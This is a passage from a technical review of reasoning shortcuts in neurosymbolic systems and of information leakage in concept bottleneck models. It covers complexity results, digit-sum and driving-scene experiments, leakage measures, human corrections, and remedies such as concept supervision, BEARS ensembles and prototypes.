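In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) treat checking a task for shortcuts as a puzzle in which one assigns a meaning to each network output so that all the constraints hold. Their introductory example has four outputs, which should mean 0, 1, 2 and 3. The first and last must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. Eight one-to-one assignments satisfy both constraints, but only one is intended, so the other seven are shortcuts.

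Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed shortcut against the constraints, but no known algorithm can rule out all shortcuts in polynomial time for every set of constraints. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, like the weighted model counting that DeepProbLog uses to compute its answers. Finding the smallest set of extra constraints that would remove all the shortcuts is NP-hard.

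If you can swap two meanings and the constraints still hold, there is a shortcut. Takemura and colleagues show that checking every pair can still miss shortcuts, because three or more meanings can sometimes trade places in a cycle when no two can. These complexity results all describe the worst case, and for small tasks like the car's, the whole count takes a minute with pencil and paper.

### Experiments on digits and driving

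The theorems show that networks can learn shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training networks with DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks on tasks for which they knew the correct symbols.

The first task was the three-bit one, with all eight combinations in the training set. The network received the true bits as input, so it could have produced the correct symbols by copying them. For each method, the researchers trained networks from different random starts until they had 30 that fitted the answers almost perfectly, and then checked the symbols. All of these networks had learned a shortcut. On sums of two handwritten digits, again with all 100 pairs in the training set, the share of networks that had learned a shortcut was 97% for DeepProbLog, 83% for the semantic loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks. When the researchers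 had a single network read each bit or digit separately, the share fell to zero for all three methods on both tasks, as expected from the counts.

In the next experiments the networks read each digit separately from the start, but the training sets were incomplete. One had only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, made up of the even pairs 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8 and the odd pairs 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9, each in both orders. A network trained on these pairs can misread every digit as the one five places away (0 as 5, 5 as 0, 1 as 6 and so on) and still get every sum in the training set right. For example, it reads 4 + 8 as 9 + 3, which is also 12.

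Another training set had only 0 + 1, 0 + 2 and 1 + 3. The only mappings that fit these sums are the intended one and one that maps 0 to 1, 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and 3 to 4.

The researchers also used BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes with 16,000 training frames. The system has to predict which of four actions are possible (moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right) by way of 21 symbols such as "road clear" and "obstacle". They tested only DeepProbLog here, because it was the only one of the three that guarantees compliance with the safety rules. The table shows average F1 scores over ten runs, on a scale where 100 is perfect:

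| Task | Method | Answers | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even and odd pairs | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Even and odd pairs | Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Even and odd pairs | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Three sums | DeepProbLog | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Three sums | Semantic loss | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| Three sums | Logic Tensor Networks | 67.4 | 0.0 |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog with concept supervision | 68.2 | 60.5 |

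I find the semantic loss result on three sums the hardest of these to put down to bad luck. There was one right mapping and one wrong one, and a symbol score of 0.0 over ten runs means the networks almost always learned the wrong one. Training on the products of the same digits as well as the sums raised the symbol scores to 98 or more for all three methods. The wrong mapping turns 0 × 2 into 1 × 1, which gives the wrong product, so it was no longer an optimum.

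Shortcuts explain only part of the low symbol score in the driving result. Even with concept supervision, the score was only about 60, so a good part of the distance from 39 to 100 must come from difficult images and poor annotations. For left turns, for example, annotators had marked many symbols as absent when the action required them. The gap between 39 and 60 is better evidence of shortcuts, and so are the errors themselves. For some actions, the front end gave the same combination of symbols whatever was in the scene. The system with the better symbols was also slightly worse at predicting actions, so an engineer who compared the two only by their actions would have picked the one with the less accurate symbols.

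### How common shortcuts are

Marconato and colleagues say it is difficult to gauge how often systems in real applications learn shortcuts. They cite nine papers in which systems with standard training learned them on research tasks. Most of the experiments above used small tasks, and the researchers had designed some of these to be vulnerable to shortcuts.

The number of perfect mappings is a poor guide to the chance that a network will learn the right one, because the formula treats all mappings as equally available, whereas a real network finds some much easier to learn than others. For the rules about moving forward and stopping in BDD-OIA, that number has almost 700 digits, but the chance of learning the right mapping is not necessarily close to zero. Pedestrians look more like other pedestrians than like traffic lights, which should make it harder to learn a mapping that mixes them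 up in some complicated way. This is less of an obstacle to "always red light", which only requires the network to detect anything that calls for stopping.

If each answer can come from only one combination of symbols, a system that answers correctly must have the correct symbols, so shortcuts are impossible. Few practical rules are like this. Digit addition is also safe from shortcuts if the same network reads each image separately and the training set covers all the pairs. Concept supervision for every combination of symbols rules out shortcuts too, but it requires a lot of labelling.

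The argument also doesn't apply to a front end that wasn't trained on the final answers, like the Gemini model that Stein and colleagues prompted. Gemini had learned what "metal" and "rubber" mean from other data, so the rules of the task didn't push it to swap them. Its misreading of the metal cylinder was a perception error.

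## Hidden information in concept scores

A system trained only on final answers can learn the wrong symbols, so an obvious remedy is to label the symbols as well. A *concept bottleneck model*, proposed by Pang Wei Koh and colleagues in 2020, does this. Its front end learns to predict concepts that people have named and labelled, and a second stage predicts the answer from those concepts alone. One such model predicts 112 attributes, such as wing colour, from a photograph of a bird and uses them to choose among 200 species. Another grades arthritis in knee X-rays from ten clinical signs. Engineers write the car's stop rule before training, whereas the second stage of a concept bottleneck model usually learns from data how the concepts relate to the answer, using a small network or a single layer of weights.

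A concept usually reaches the second stage as a score, such as 0.83 for "bone spur". A person reads this as "probably true", but training can make the second stage respond differently to 0.83 and 0.97. Suppose the front end gives about 0.83 to badly damaged knees with spurs and about 0.97 to mildly damaged knees with spurs. Both scores round to "true", so the concept predictions are just as accurate, but the second stage can use the exact scores to infer how bad the arthritis is. Information about the answer in a concept's score beyond what its name conveys is called *leakage*. It undermines the attraction of this design, which is that anyone who reads the list of concepts should know everything the answer rests on.

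### How irrelevant concepts can reveal the answer

Suppose a front end has learned the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5" from handwritten digits. The task is to tell odd digits from even ones, in a set of images that contains no 4s or 5s. Both concepts are false for every image, so they should be useless. The scores might look like this:

| Image | "is a 4" | "is a 5" | Both rounded | Correct answer |
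|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | false, false | odd |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.03 | false, false | odd |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.21 | false, false | even |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.12 | false, false | even |

If the second stage receives only the rounded values, all four rows are the same and it can do no better than chance. With the scores, it can answer "even" whenever the "is a 5" score is higher than the "is a 4" score, and be right every time. This works because the "is a 5" score depends on how far an image is from the boundary between 5s and everything else. A 6 shares its lower curve with a 5, so it is closer to that boundary than a 7 is.

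Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, ran a stricter version of this test. They left 4s and 5s out of the training images too, and trained the front end before the second stage, so nothing in its training pushed it to encode whether a digit was odd or even. The second stage still got 69% of the answers right from the two scores, whereas the true concept labels would have given 50%.

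They then tried meaningless concepts, made by drawing random planes through the space of pixel values and labelling each image by the side it fell on. With 100 of these concepts, the second stage distinguished odd from even with 92% accuracy using the scores and 78% using true-or-false values. (A network that used the pixels directly reached 99%.) So a concept can be very useful for predicting an answer it has nothing to do with. The 78% also shows that rounding the scores does not fully solve the problem, since a hundred yes-or-no facts about an image reveal a lot about it even if none of them means anything to a person.

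### Training the two stages together

Leakage was a by-product in these experiments, but *joint training*, in which engineers train both stages at once to get the concepts and the answers right, encourages it. In *sequential* training, the front end learns the concepts before the second stage learns from its scores. In *independent* training, the second stage learns from the true concept labels and receives the front end's scores only once the model is in use.

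*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) compared the three training methods on knee X-rays, allowing each model only one of the ten concepts. The baseline predicted the arthritis grade from the true value of that concept. Its root mean square error was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept, and the independently trained models had similar errors of 0.58 to 0.79. The jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, nearly as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. If they had relied only on their one concept, they should not have beaten the baseline by so much.

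Joint training can even lead concept scores to carry information about a concept that is missing from the list. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments, the task was to tell whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only the first two. Someone who knows only those two signs can be right at most 75% of the time, because the signs settle the answer when they agree but leave a 50-50 guess when they differ. The model was right more than 90% of the time.

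### Measuring leakage

Leakage is hard to notice because both the concepts and the answers still look accurate. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a "young" score that encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict "male".

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure it by comparing each score with the true concept:

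CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i, y) − I(c_i, y)] / H(y))

Here y is the answer, c_i is the true value of concept i and ĉ_i is its score. H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing the concepts, and I is *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. CTL, for "concepts-task leakage", is the share of the uncertainty about the answer that the score removes and the true concept would not. For the four digits above it is 1, the maximum, because the true value of "is a 4" gives no information about odd or even, while the score determines which it is. A related measure, ICL, is how much more information two scores give about each other than the true concepts do.

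These measures apply to one concept or one pair of concepts at a time. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead defines leakage for the whole list of concepts, as the information that all the scores together add about the answer once the true-or-false values are known.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports an average CTL of 0.05 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and about 0.10 for two designs that represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one. These figures each come from a single training run. A fourth design scored only 0.002, because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. A very low score can therefore mean either that the concepts contain little hidden information or that the model doesn't use them to predict the answer.

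The numbers also depend on how researchers estimate them. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier to estimate a similar quantity and finds that the choice of classifier affects how stable the result is. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) avoids this problem with a simpler test, which shuffles the concept labels among the training images, retrains the model and checks its accuracy. Because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, a model that depends on its concepts should fail. By this test and a second one, the paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, but a model whose concept labels came from a vision-language model leaked strongly.

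### When a person corrects a concept

Correction is one of the main selling points of these models. A radiologist who sees that the front end has missed a bone spur can set the concept to "true", and the grade should improve. Parisini and colleagues tested this on pairs of models that looked equally good. They replaced every score with the true value and recorded how far the answers fell short of those from a second stage trained on true concepts:

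| Data | Model | Concepts right | Answers right | Shortfall after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of numbers | less leaky | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| Table of numbers | leakier | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30 points |
| Flat shapes | less leaky | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| Flat shapes | leakier | 99.2% | 96.5% | 14 points |
| Coloured 3D shapes | less leaky | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Coloured 3D shapes | leakier | 100% | 100% | 67 points |

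In the last pair, the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so "correcting" a concept only replaced a score such as 0.83 with 1. Someone who confirmed the model's own concepts would have lowered its accuracy from 100% to about 33%.

A medical example from the same paper shows the danger. A model recommends cancer treatment from concepts that describe a biopsy, such as the tumour's grade, which measures how aggressive it looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so training may hide that information in the grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade then also erases the information about spread, and the recommendation changes for a reason unrelated to the grade.

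In ordinary concept bottleneck models, a drop in accuracy after correct interventions proves leakage, but leakage may also be present without a drop. On all eight datasets, CTL was higher in models with a larger shortfall, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.84.

*Concept embedding models* often respond well to corrections even though they leak heavily. For each concept, they compute two lists of numbers from the image, one for "true" and one for "false", and a correction switches between them. In one experiment that Parisini and colleagues cite, removing up to 90% of the bird concepts left accuracy essentially unchanged. Many of these models are trained with corrected concepts, and Parisini and colleagues found that on two of five datasets this had put more information about the answer into whichever list the concept's true value selects. A correction can then improve the answer by switching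 the model to that list, so the improvement does not show that the model uses the concept as a person would.

### What it costs to prevent leakage

The safest design trains the two stages independently and uses *hard* concepts, which the model rounds to true or false before the second stage. Parisini and colleagues measured leakage close to zero in such models on every dataset. The loss of accuracy depends on how complete the concepts are. With all ten knee concepts, Margeloiu and colleagues' independently trained model had an error of 0.44, only slightly above the 0.42 for joint and sequential training. The loss can be large when important concepts are missing.

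Rounding also discards the front end's uncertainty. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) proposes running the front end several times with random parts switched off and averaging the rounded results. With this method, accuracy fell to about 50% on data with deliberately uninformative concepts, as it should. On tasks where uncertainty matters, the method recovered some of the accuracy lost to rounding.

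Engineers who want to keep joint training can reduce leakage by giving more weight to the concept labels, but some leakage remains, and too much weight can stop the model from learning the task. Parisini and colleagues also found more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed concepts, and in 7 of 9 when the second stage was a single layer of weights, too simple for the task. Choosing a simple second stage because it is easy to read can therefore increase leakage.

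Another option is to add a *side channel*, a set of extra, unnamed outputs meant to carry whatever the concepts miss, so that the named concepts stay free of hidden information. When Mahinpei and colleagues added one extra output to the model with two of the three signs, that output did not reliably pick up the missing sign, and the named concepts still leaked. According to *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), side channels make hard models more accurate but harder to interpret and correct.

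### Is leakage worth having?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. An independently trained model with only 22 of the 112 bird concepts identified 47.6% of the birds, while a model with the same concepts and 500 unnamed outputs identified 73.3%.

Such a model normally stops responding to corrections because its second stage can produce answers without the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for wrong answers given when every concept is set to its true value. This encourages the second stage to use the concepts, so the unnamed outputs need to supply only the information the concepts lack. With this penalty, the 73.3% model became more accurate as people supplied more true concept values.

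This is good evidence that leakage and useful corrections can coexist. Espinosa Zarlenga also claims that the leaky model is no less interpretable by the usual measures. For each species, he compared the five largest weights in the leaky model's second stage with those in the independently trained model. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, compared with 4.5 between two independently trained models with different random starts and 2.0 between the independent model and a leaky model without the penalty.

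The match shows that the two models rank the named concepts in much the same way, but the unnamed outputs could still matter, because 500 small weights can have a large combined effect. On at least a quarter of the test images, the leaky model was right and the other was wrong. For those images, the 22 concepts are probably not the whole reason for the leaky model's answer, and a user cannot tell which images these are.

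Espinosa Zarlenga replies that if concepts are missing, a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either. This seems wrong for hard concepts. Such a model will misidentify more birds than a leaky one, but each of its answers, right or wrong, follows from the concepts on the list. The list just cannot explain why the bird belongs to its actual species. The reply therefore supports leakage as a way to make a model more useful, but doesn't show that a leaky model's explanations are faithful.

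Missing concepts may also account for less of the accuracy gap than the argument implies. When Parisini and colleagues gave a second stage the true values of 22 bird concepts, it identified 84% of the birds. Their second stage was more flexible than the one that scored 47.6%, but much of the difference probably comes from misread concepts. A better front end could correct those errors without any leakage.

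For an app that names birds, the extra accuracy is probably worth more than a complete explanation. In high-risk settings, Parisini and colleagues would abandon the concept-based approach if the list of concepts is too incomplete and nobody can label more. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may badly affect corrections when the data differ from the training data, which is a serious concession for medicine or driving.

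### When a logic program blocks leakage

A logic program written in advance prevents the trick in the digit example, because training cannot make it treat 0.04 and 0.21 as a code. Marra and colleagues point out that a general-purpose network that receives 0.7 and 0.2 need not combine them as probabilities. A probabilistic logic program always combines them that way, and if no rule links "is a 5" to odd or even, the decimals of that score cannot affect the answer.

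Some leakage can still occur when the program receives probabilities. Suppose the car should also stop when the vehicle ahead brakes, but the program has no symbol for brake lights. Training on both concept labels and actions might lead the front end to give "red light" and "pedestrian" probabilities of 0.3 each whenever brake lights are in view. The rule then gives "stop" a probability of 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, so the car stops although both symbols are probably false. If a person corrected both to "false", the car would drive on.

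Rounding the symbols before applying the rules stops hidden information from passing through them in this way. Brake lights could then make the car stop only if the front end reported a red light or a pedestrian that was not there, and anyone could spot that error by comparing the symbols with the image. The car would probably miss some stops that it used to make, just as hard concepts reduce accuracy elsewhere. The symbols could still have the wrong meanings, as in a reasoning shortcut.

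Systems that use rules only as a training penalty lack this protection, because a network still produces the decision. Systems that learn their rules from data also lack it. Marconato and colleagues report that such systems do not necessarily learn the right rules, even when concept supervision makes their symbols accurate.

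## Finding and correcting wrongly learned symbols

If a car's front end turns on "red light" for every pedestrian, the car still stops whenever it should, so testing its decisions will not reveal the error. *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (Bembenek and Murray, 2024) distinguishes two standards. A system is *output correct* on an input if its final answer is right, and *symbol correct* if its front end gives the program the right symbols. If the program is correct, right symbols guarantee a right answer. Wrong symbols can also produce a right answer, as when a system that adds handwritten digits reads a 3 and a 5 as two 4s and still answers 8.

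Formal verification and reusing symbols with new rules need the stricter standard. An engineer can turn an adder that identifies its symbols correctly into a subtractor by changing one line of the program. With the same change, the system that read its inputs as two 4s would output 0 instead of −2.

Recent results on driving scenes show that a hybrid system's decisions reveal little about how well it has learned its symbols. Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, trained several hybrid systems to choose between stopping and driving forward using six symbols. All of them chose correctly about 77% of the time, although their F1 scores for the symbols (1 is perfect) ranged from 0.28 to 0.36 without concept supervision (labels for the symbols during training) and reached 0.46 with full concept supervision.

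A system's confidence in its answers is also a poor warning of wrongly learned symbols. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) tested DeepProbLog on sums of the digits 0 to 4, with training pairs that fix only the meaning of 0. The system got at least 90% of the sums right but only about 43% of the digits. Its *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 2 percentage points for the sums and 69 for the digits.

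### Checks before and after training

Engineers can check a task for shortcuts before they train a network. Marconato and colleagues describe a tool, countrss, that writes the rules and training situations as a logical formula whose solutions correspond to shortcuts, then estimates the number of solutions. To keep the formula manageable, they assume that the front end processes each object separately, so the tool can miss shortcuts available to a network that reads the whole image. Takemura and colleagues offer a procedure that checks whether the constraints allow any meanings besides the intended ones, without counting them. Both checks examine only the task, so engineers can't use them to find out which mapping a particular network has learned.

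For that, someone has to label the symbols in a sample of images and compare them with the front end's output. Suppose the sample has 100 dashcam images and the front end has learned the "always red light" mapping. A *confusion table* would look like this:

| Actually in the image | Output: neither | Output: red light | Output: pedestrian | Output: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
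| Red light only | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian only | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Red light and pedestrian | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

All 100 stop-or-go decisions are correct. The "pedestrian" symbol is correct in 70 images, but only because those images have no pedestrian. It misses the pedestrians in the other 30, so its F1 score is 0. The table also shows what the system labeled the pedestrians as instead, which no single score can show.

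*Concept collapse*, which can be calculated from such a table, is the fraction of possible symbol combinations that the front end never outputs. It equals 1 − p/m, where m is the number of possible combinations and p is the number that the front end ever outputs. Here it is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. If the front end had swapped the two symbols, the collapse would be 0, because all four combinations would still appear. A swap is easier to repair than a collapse because an engineer who sees it in the table can exchange the two names. Renaming cannot separate pedestrians from red lights once the front end gives them the same output.

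Checking for shortcuts can take far fewer images than training, because a shortcut is systematic and shows up in nearly every image of the affected kind. Rare failures are harder to exclude. If a front end makes no mistakes on 100 randomly chosen images, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), and the sample might not include a pedestrian at a red light.

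If nobody can label even a small sample, engineers can train several networks to answer accurately and compare their symbols. If the symbols disagree, the correct answers do not determine what the symbols mean. Agreement is weaker evidence that they do, since the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

### Giving the training more information

The remedies for shortcuts add information that the final answers lack. For the car, it is possible to work out how many of the 27 perfect mappings survive each one, provided the training images cover all four situations:

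| Addition to training | Perfect mappings left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 |
| Reconstruction of the image | 6 |
| Labels for "red light" only | 4 |
| The ambulance's emergency rule as a second task | 4 |
| Reconstruction and the emergency rule | 2 |
| Labels for both symbols | 1 |
| Each symbol computed from its own part of the image | 1 |

*Concept supervision* adds a penalty for each wrong symbol on labelled images. If only "red light" has labels, the front end can still output either value for "pedestrian" whenever there is a red light, which leaves four possible mappings. Labelling both symbols removes this ambiguity, but in the worst case it requires labels for every combination of symbols, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and get the rest wrong. The 21 symbols of the driving dataset BDD-OIA have about two million combinations before the rules exclude any.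 Labels also do not eliminate perception errors, which probably account for most of the shortfall that remained with full supervision in Song and Hoehndorf's experiment.

*Multi-task learning* trains the system on several tasks that share symbols, so that a shortcut has to satisfy all the rules at once. It needs answers for every task but no labels for the symbols. The choice of tasks matters. If the digit adder that saw only 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9 must also say whether the first digit is greater than the second, it can no longer read 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6, but it can still read them as 1, 4, 3 and 6. If it must give the sum and the product instead of the sum and the comparison, the only shortcuts left swap 2 with 3, 4 with 5, or both. Training on all three tasks removes those too. In the earlier experiment, which used other pairs of digits, the system learned the symbols almost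 perfectly from sums and products alone.

Engineers can also change the rules, for instance by adding the rule that a traffic light is never red and green at once. A front end that labels pedestrians as red lights will then break this rule if the training images include people crossing in front of a green light. This method needs no extra labels, but it requires an expert who can see which rule is missing, and it can't be used where the rules are fixed, as in arithmetic.

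Song and Hoehndorf make added rules less risky by treating them as tendencies. A symbol combination that breaks one of these rules keeps a reduced weight, so a single mistaken rule cannot completely exclude the correct combination. On the six-symbol driving task, their method achieved a symbol score of 0.36, the best of any system without labels. On digit sums, it raised the score from about 0.2 to 0.5, but only because the added rules included the order of the two digits, which cannot be determined from their sum. Without that rule, the score was 0.26. A mistaken rule that favours a particular shortcut can still bias the learned symbols towards that shortcut.

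*Reconstruction* of the image needs no labels and rules out mappings that merge different situations. It works best when each symbol corresponds to a distinct shape, as with digits. In a street scene, the network would first have to separate the pedestrian from the background, and Marconato and colleagues consider the method impractical for such images.

*Entropy terms* reward a system for using all its symbols about equally often over a batch of images. They are easy to add and discourage collapse, but no one has proved that they reduce the number of shortcuts. On BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues found that an entropy term raised DeepProbLog's symbol score from 39 to 48 out of 100, compared with a score of about 60 with concept labels.

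They also compared these additions on the training set of even and odd digit pairs, where a network can misread every digit as the one five places away. The table gives F1 scores for the symbols:

| Addition to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
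| Reconstruction and concept labels | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and concept labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Reconstruction fails on its own because the shortcut gives each digit a different symbol. An entropy term barely penalizes the shortcut, since it uses all ten symbols. The failure of concept labels is more surprising, because any labelled digit contradicts the shortcut. Evidently, training can still settle into a shortcut that is excluded in theory. The researchers tuned their systems for accurate answers, which may have given the labels too little weight.

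The best combination also differs between the three systems, although all three have the same shortcuts. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) likewise conclude that how engineers couple the rules to the network matters a great deal for avoiding shortcuts. They propose encoding rules and constraints in a single matrix.

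*Prototypes* make each label more useful. The front end maps each image to a point in an abstract space, and the labelled examples of a concept define its central point. A new image gets the symbol whose central point is nearest, so one image labelled 4 affects how the network classifies every similar image. According to *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), one labelled example per concept raised DeepProbLog's symbol score from 4% to 96% on the even and odd pairs, and from 25% to 94% on a set of logic puzzles about coloured shapes.

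This method makes the best use of labels of any discussed here, but it depends on images of the same concept lying close together. That is plausible for cropped images of single digits, but two dashcam images may be close because both show a wet road at dusk, even if only one has a pedestrian in it.

### One extractor for each object

The method in the last row of the car's table changes the network instead of the training signal. Suppose one part of the front end receives only the region with the traffic light and sets "red light", and another receives only the region where people walk and sets "pedestrian". On an empty road both symbols must be off, or the car would stop. When the light turns red and nobody is there, the second part's input is unchanged, so "pedestrian" stays off. The car has to stop, so "red light" must come on. By the same argument, "pedestrian" must come on when someone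 is there and the light isn't red, so only the intended mapping is left.

Even if no training image shows a pedestrian at a red light, this design allows only the correct mapping, because each part has already learned its own symbol. With the same gap in the data, a network that processes the whole image has 36 possible mappings.

Separating the objects in an input can also require labelling, because someone has to mark where the objects are unless a pretrained object detector finds them, and the detector makes mistakes. Separation therefore suits inputs whose objects are easy to separate, such as digits, better than street scenes. It also doesn't always prevent wrongly learned symbols, since the networks in the experiment on even and odd pairs learned them despite reading each digit separately.

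### Making the system doubtful about its symbols

If some shortcuts remain, the front end could at least have low confidence in the symbols they affect. The BEARS method trains several front ends, one after another. Each has to get the answers right, but training also rewards it for giving symbols that differ from the average of the earlier ones. The system then averages the outputs of all the front ends. If the answers leave a symbol's meaning open, the front ends can disagree, which makes the average uncertain. They have to agree on symbols whose meaning the answers determine, so the average stays confident there.

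For example, one front end might call both pedestrians and red lights "red light", while another calls both "pedestrian". When a person is in the road, averaging their outputs gives each symbol a probability of 0.5, and both front ends still make the car stop. The ambulance, which used to drive on with full confidence, now assigns a probability of 0.5 to having to stop. It might still decide wrongly, but an engineer could program it to slow down or alert someone when a symbol is this uncertain.

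On the sums of digits from 0 to 4, BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's calibration error for the symbols from 69 to 37 points. An ordinary ensemble, without the knowledge-based reward for disagreeing, reduced it only to 64. BEARS was correctly confident about 0 and uncertain about the other digits. On BDD-OIA, BEARS reduced the error from 84 to 58 points for all symbols jointly, and from 75 to 14 for the group of symbols used to decide between moving forward and stopping. Ensembles of 5 to 10 front ends were enough, though each one adds training time.

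These uncertainty estimates can also guide labelling. On a task with coloured shapes, the researchers requested labels for the objects whose symbols were most uncertain. With BEARS, DeepProbLog exceeded 90% symbol accuracy after 50 requests. When they used DeepProbLog's own confidence to choose the objects, accuracy levelled off at around 75%, no better than with randomly chosen objects.

Song and Hoehndorf's newer results are more mixed. On the six-symbol driving task, an ensemble of three had a calibration error of 18 points, against 35 for DeepProbLog. On a three-bit logic task, the ensemble's error was higher than DeepProbLog's, at 18 points against 11. The ensemble's symbols on the driving task were also no more accurate than DeepProbLog's (0.29 against 0.31), so better calibration alerts people to bad symbols but doesn't correct them.

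*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes ideal doubt as an even spread of probability over all the symbol combinations that the training answers do not distinguish. For a pedestrian alone in the road, these are "red light only", "pedestrian only" and "both", so each should get a probability of 1/3. Each symbol appears in two of the three combinations, which gives it a probability of 2/3. As with the red blur, a single front end that treats the symbols as independent would then leave a 1/3 × 1/3, or 11%, chance that neither is present and the car drives on. Training on the answers penalizes this, which pushes such a front end back towards false certainty.

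An ensemble avoids the difficulty because it averages complete readings of the scene. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes a single network that starts with every symbol blank and fills them in over several steps. Later steps can use the symbols already filled in, so once the network has filled in "no red light", it can predict "pedestrian" with certainty. The paper reports that the network matches or exceeds BEARS in calibration and in symbol accuracy on unfamiliar data.

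### Pretrained models as suppliers of symbols

The result that answers alone cannot guarantee correct symbols assumes that the network gets no other information about those symbols, as Bembenek and Murray point out. A pretrained vision-language model has plenty of such information from huge numbers of captioned images, so an engineer can ask it whether there is a pedestrian in the picture. Marconato and colleagues suggest that pretraining works partly like concept supervision and partly like training on many tasks at once.

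Stein and colleagues compared this approach with front ends trained for each task, using the best system of each kind. The prompted models were more accurate by 39 percentage points on questions about family relations and 15 on pictures of simple objects. But the trained systems were better by 11 points on sums of five handwritten digits, 25 on handwritten formulas and 31 on naming plants from leaves. The prompted models included Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are old by the standards of late 2026. Larger models did better in these tests, so current ones would probably close some of the gap.

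The trained system did not always have better symbols when it scored higher. For leaves that the trained system named correctly and Gemini did not, most human raters disagreed with the trained system's symbols for the leaf's edge (59%) and shape (60%). The raters did not agree closely with each other, so these figures are rough. The trained front ends were also more fragile. When the researchers added a little noise to the images of handwritten formulas, accuracy fell by 21 points for the trained system and 6 for the prompted one.

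Marconato and colleagues cite 2025 studies by Debole and colleagues and by Wüst and colleagues that found pretrained models can misidentify even basic visual concepts. This limits the use of these models as a source of concept labels, because a front end trained on those labels may learn the mistakes. An engineer still needs a confusion table for the car's cameras and the streets where it will drive.

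The symbols from a pretrained vision-language model are more likely to match their names, because the names come from ordinary language instead of being attached by a programmer to an arbitrary output. But it is harder to find out how the model arrives at a symbol such as "pedestrian". The front end for handwritten digits can be a small network that does one job, whereas a vision-language model has billions of weights, and its maker may not let anyone inspect them.

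### Looking inside the front end

*Mechanistic interpretability* tries to work out what the parts of a network compute. Its basic unit is the *circuit*, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) defines as a part of the network's computational graph that implements a specific behaviour. Sawant and Krejčí describe the work as a cycle in which researchers divide the network into components, hypothesise what each one does, and test each hypothesis by changing the component's activity and observing the effect. If a hypothesis fails, they revise it.

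For the car, a circuit study could explain an entry in the confusion table. Suppose the symbol "pedestrian" is correct in every labelled image. Researchers might find that it depends on a component that detects the stripes of a crossing, and confirm this by switching the component off. They would then expect the symbol to fail for someone crossing elsewhere, even if the sample had no such image. Predicting such failures is the main thing a circuit study could add, because a labelled sample only covers the conditions under which it was collected.

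When a network has collapsed two concepts, such as pedestrians and red lights, into one symbol, a *probe* could show whether the symbol is repairable. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity, in this case to tell the two concepts apart. If it succeeds, the network still distinguishes them internally and only the last step merges them, so retraining that step on a few labels might be enough. However, Sawant and Krejčí point out that a probe shows that information is present, not that the network uses it.

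These methods are laborious, and a partial account of a circuit may omit the component that matters on an unfamiliar street. Sawant and Krejčí also describe single neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to say what such a neuron represents.

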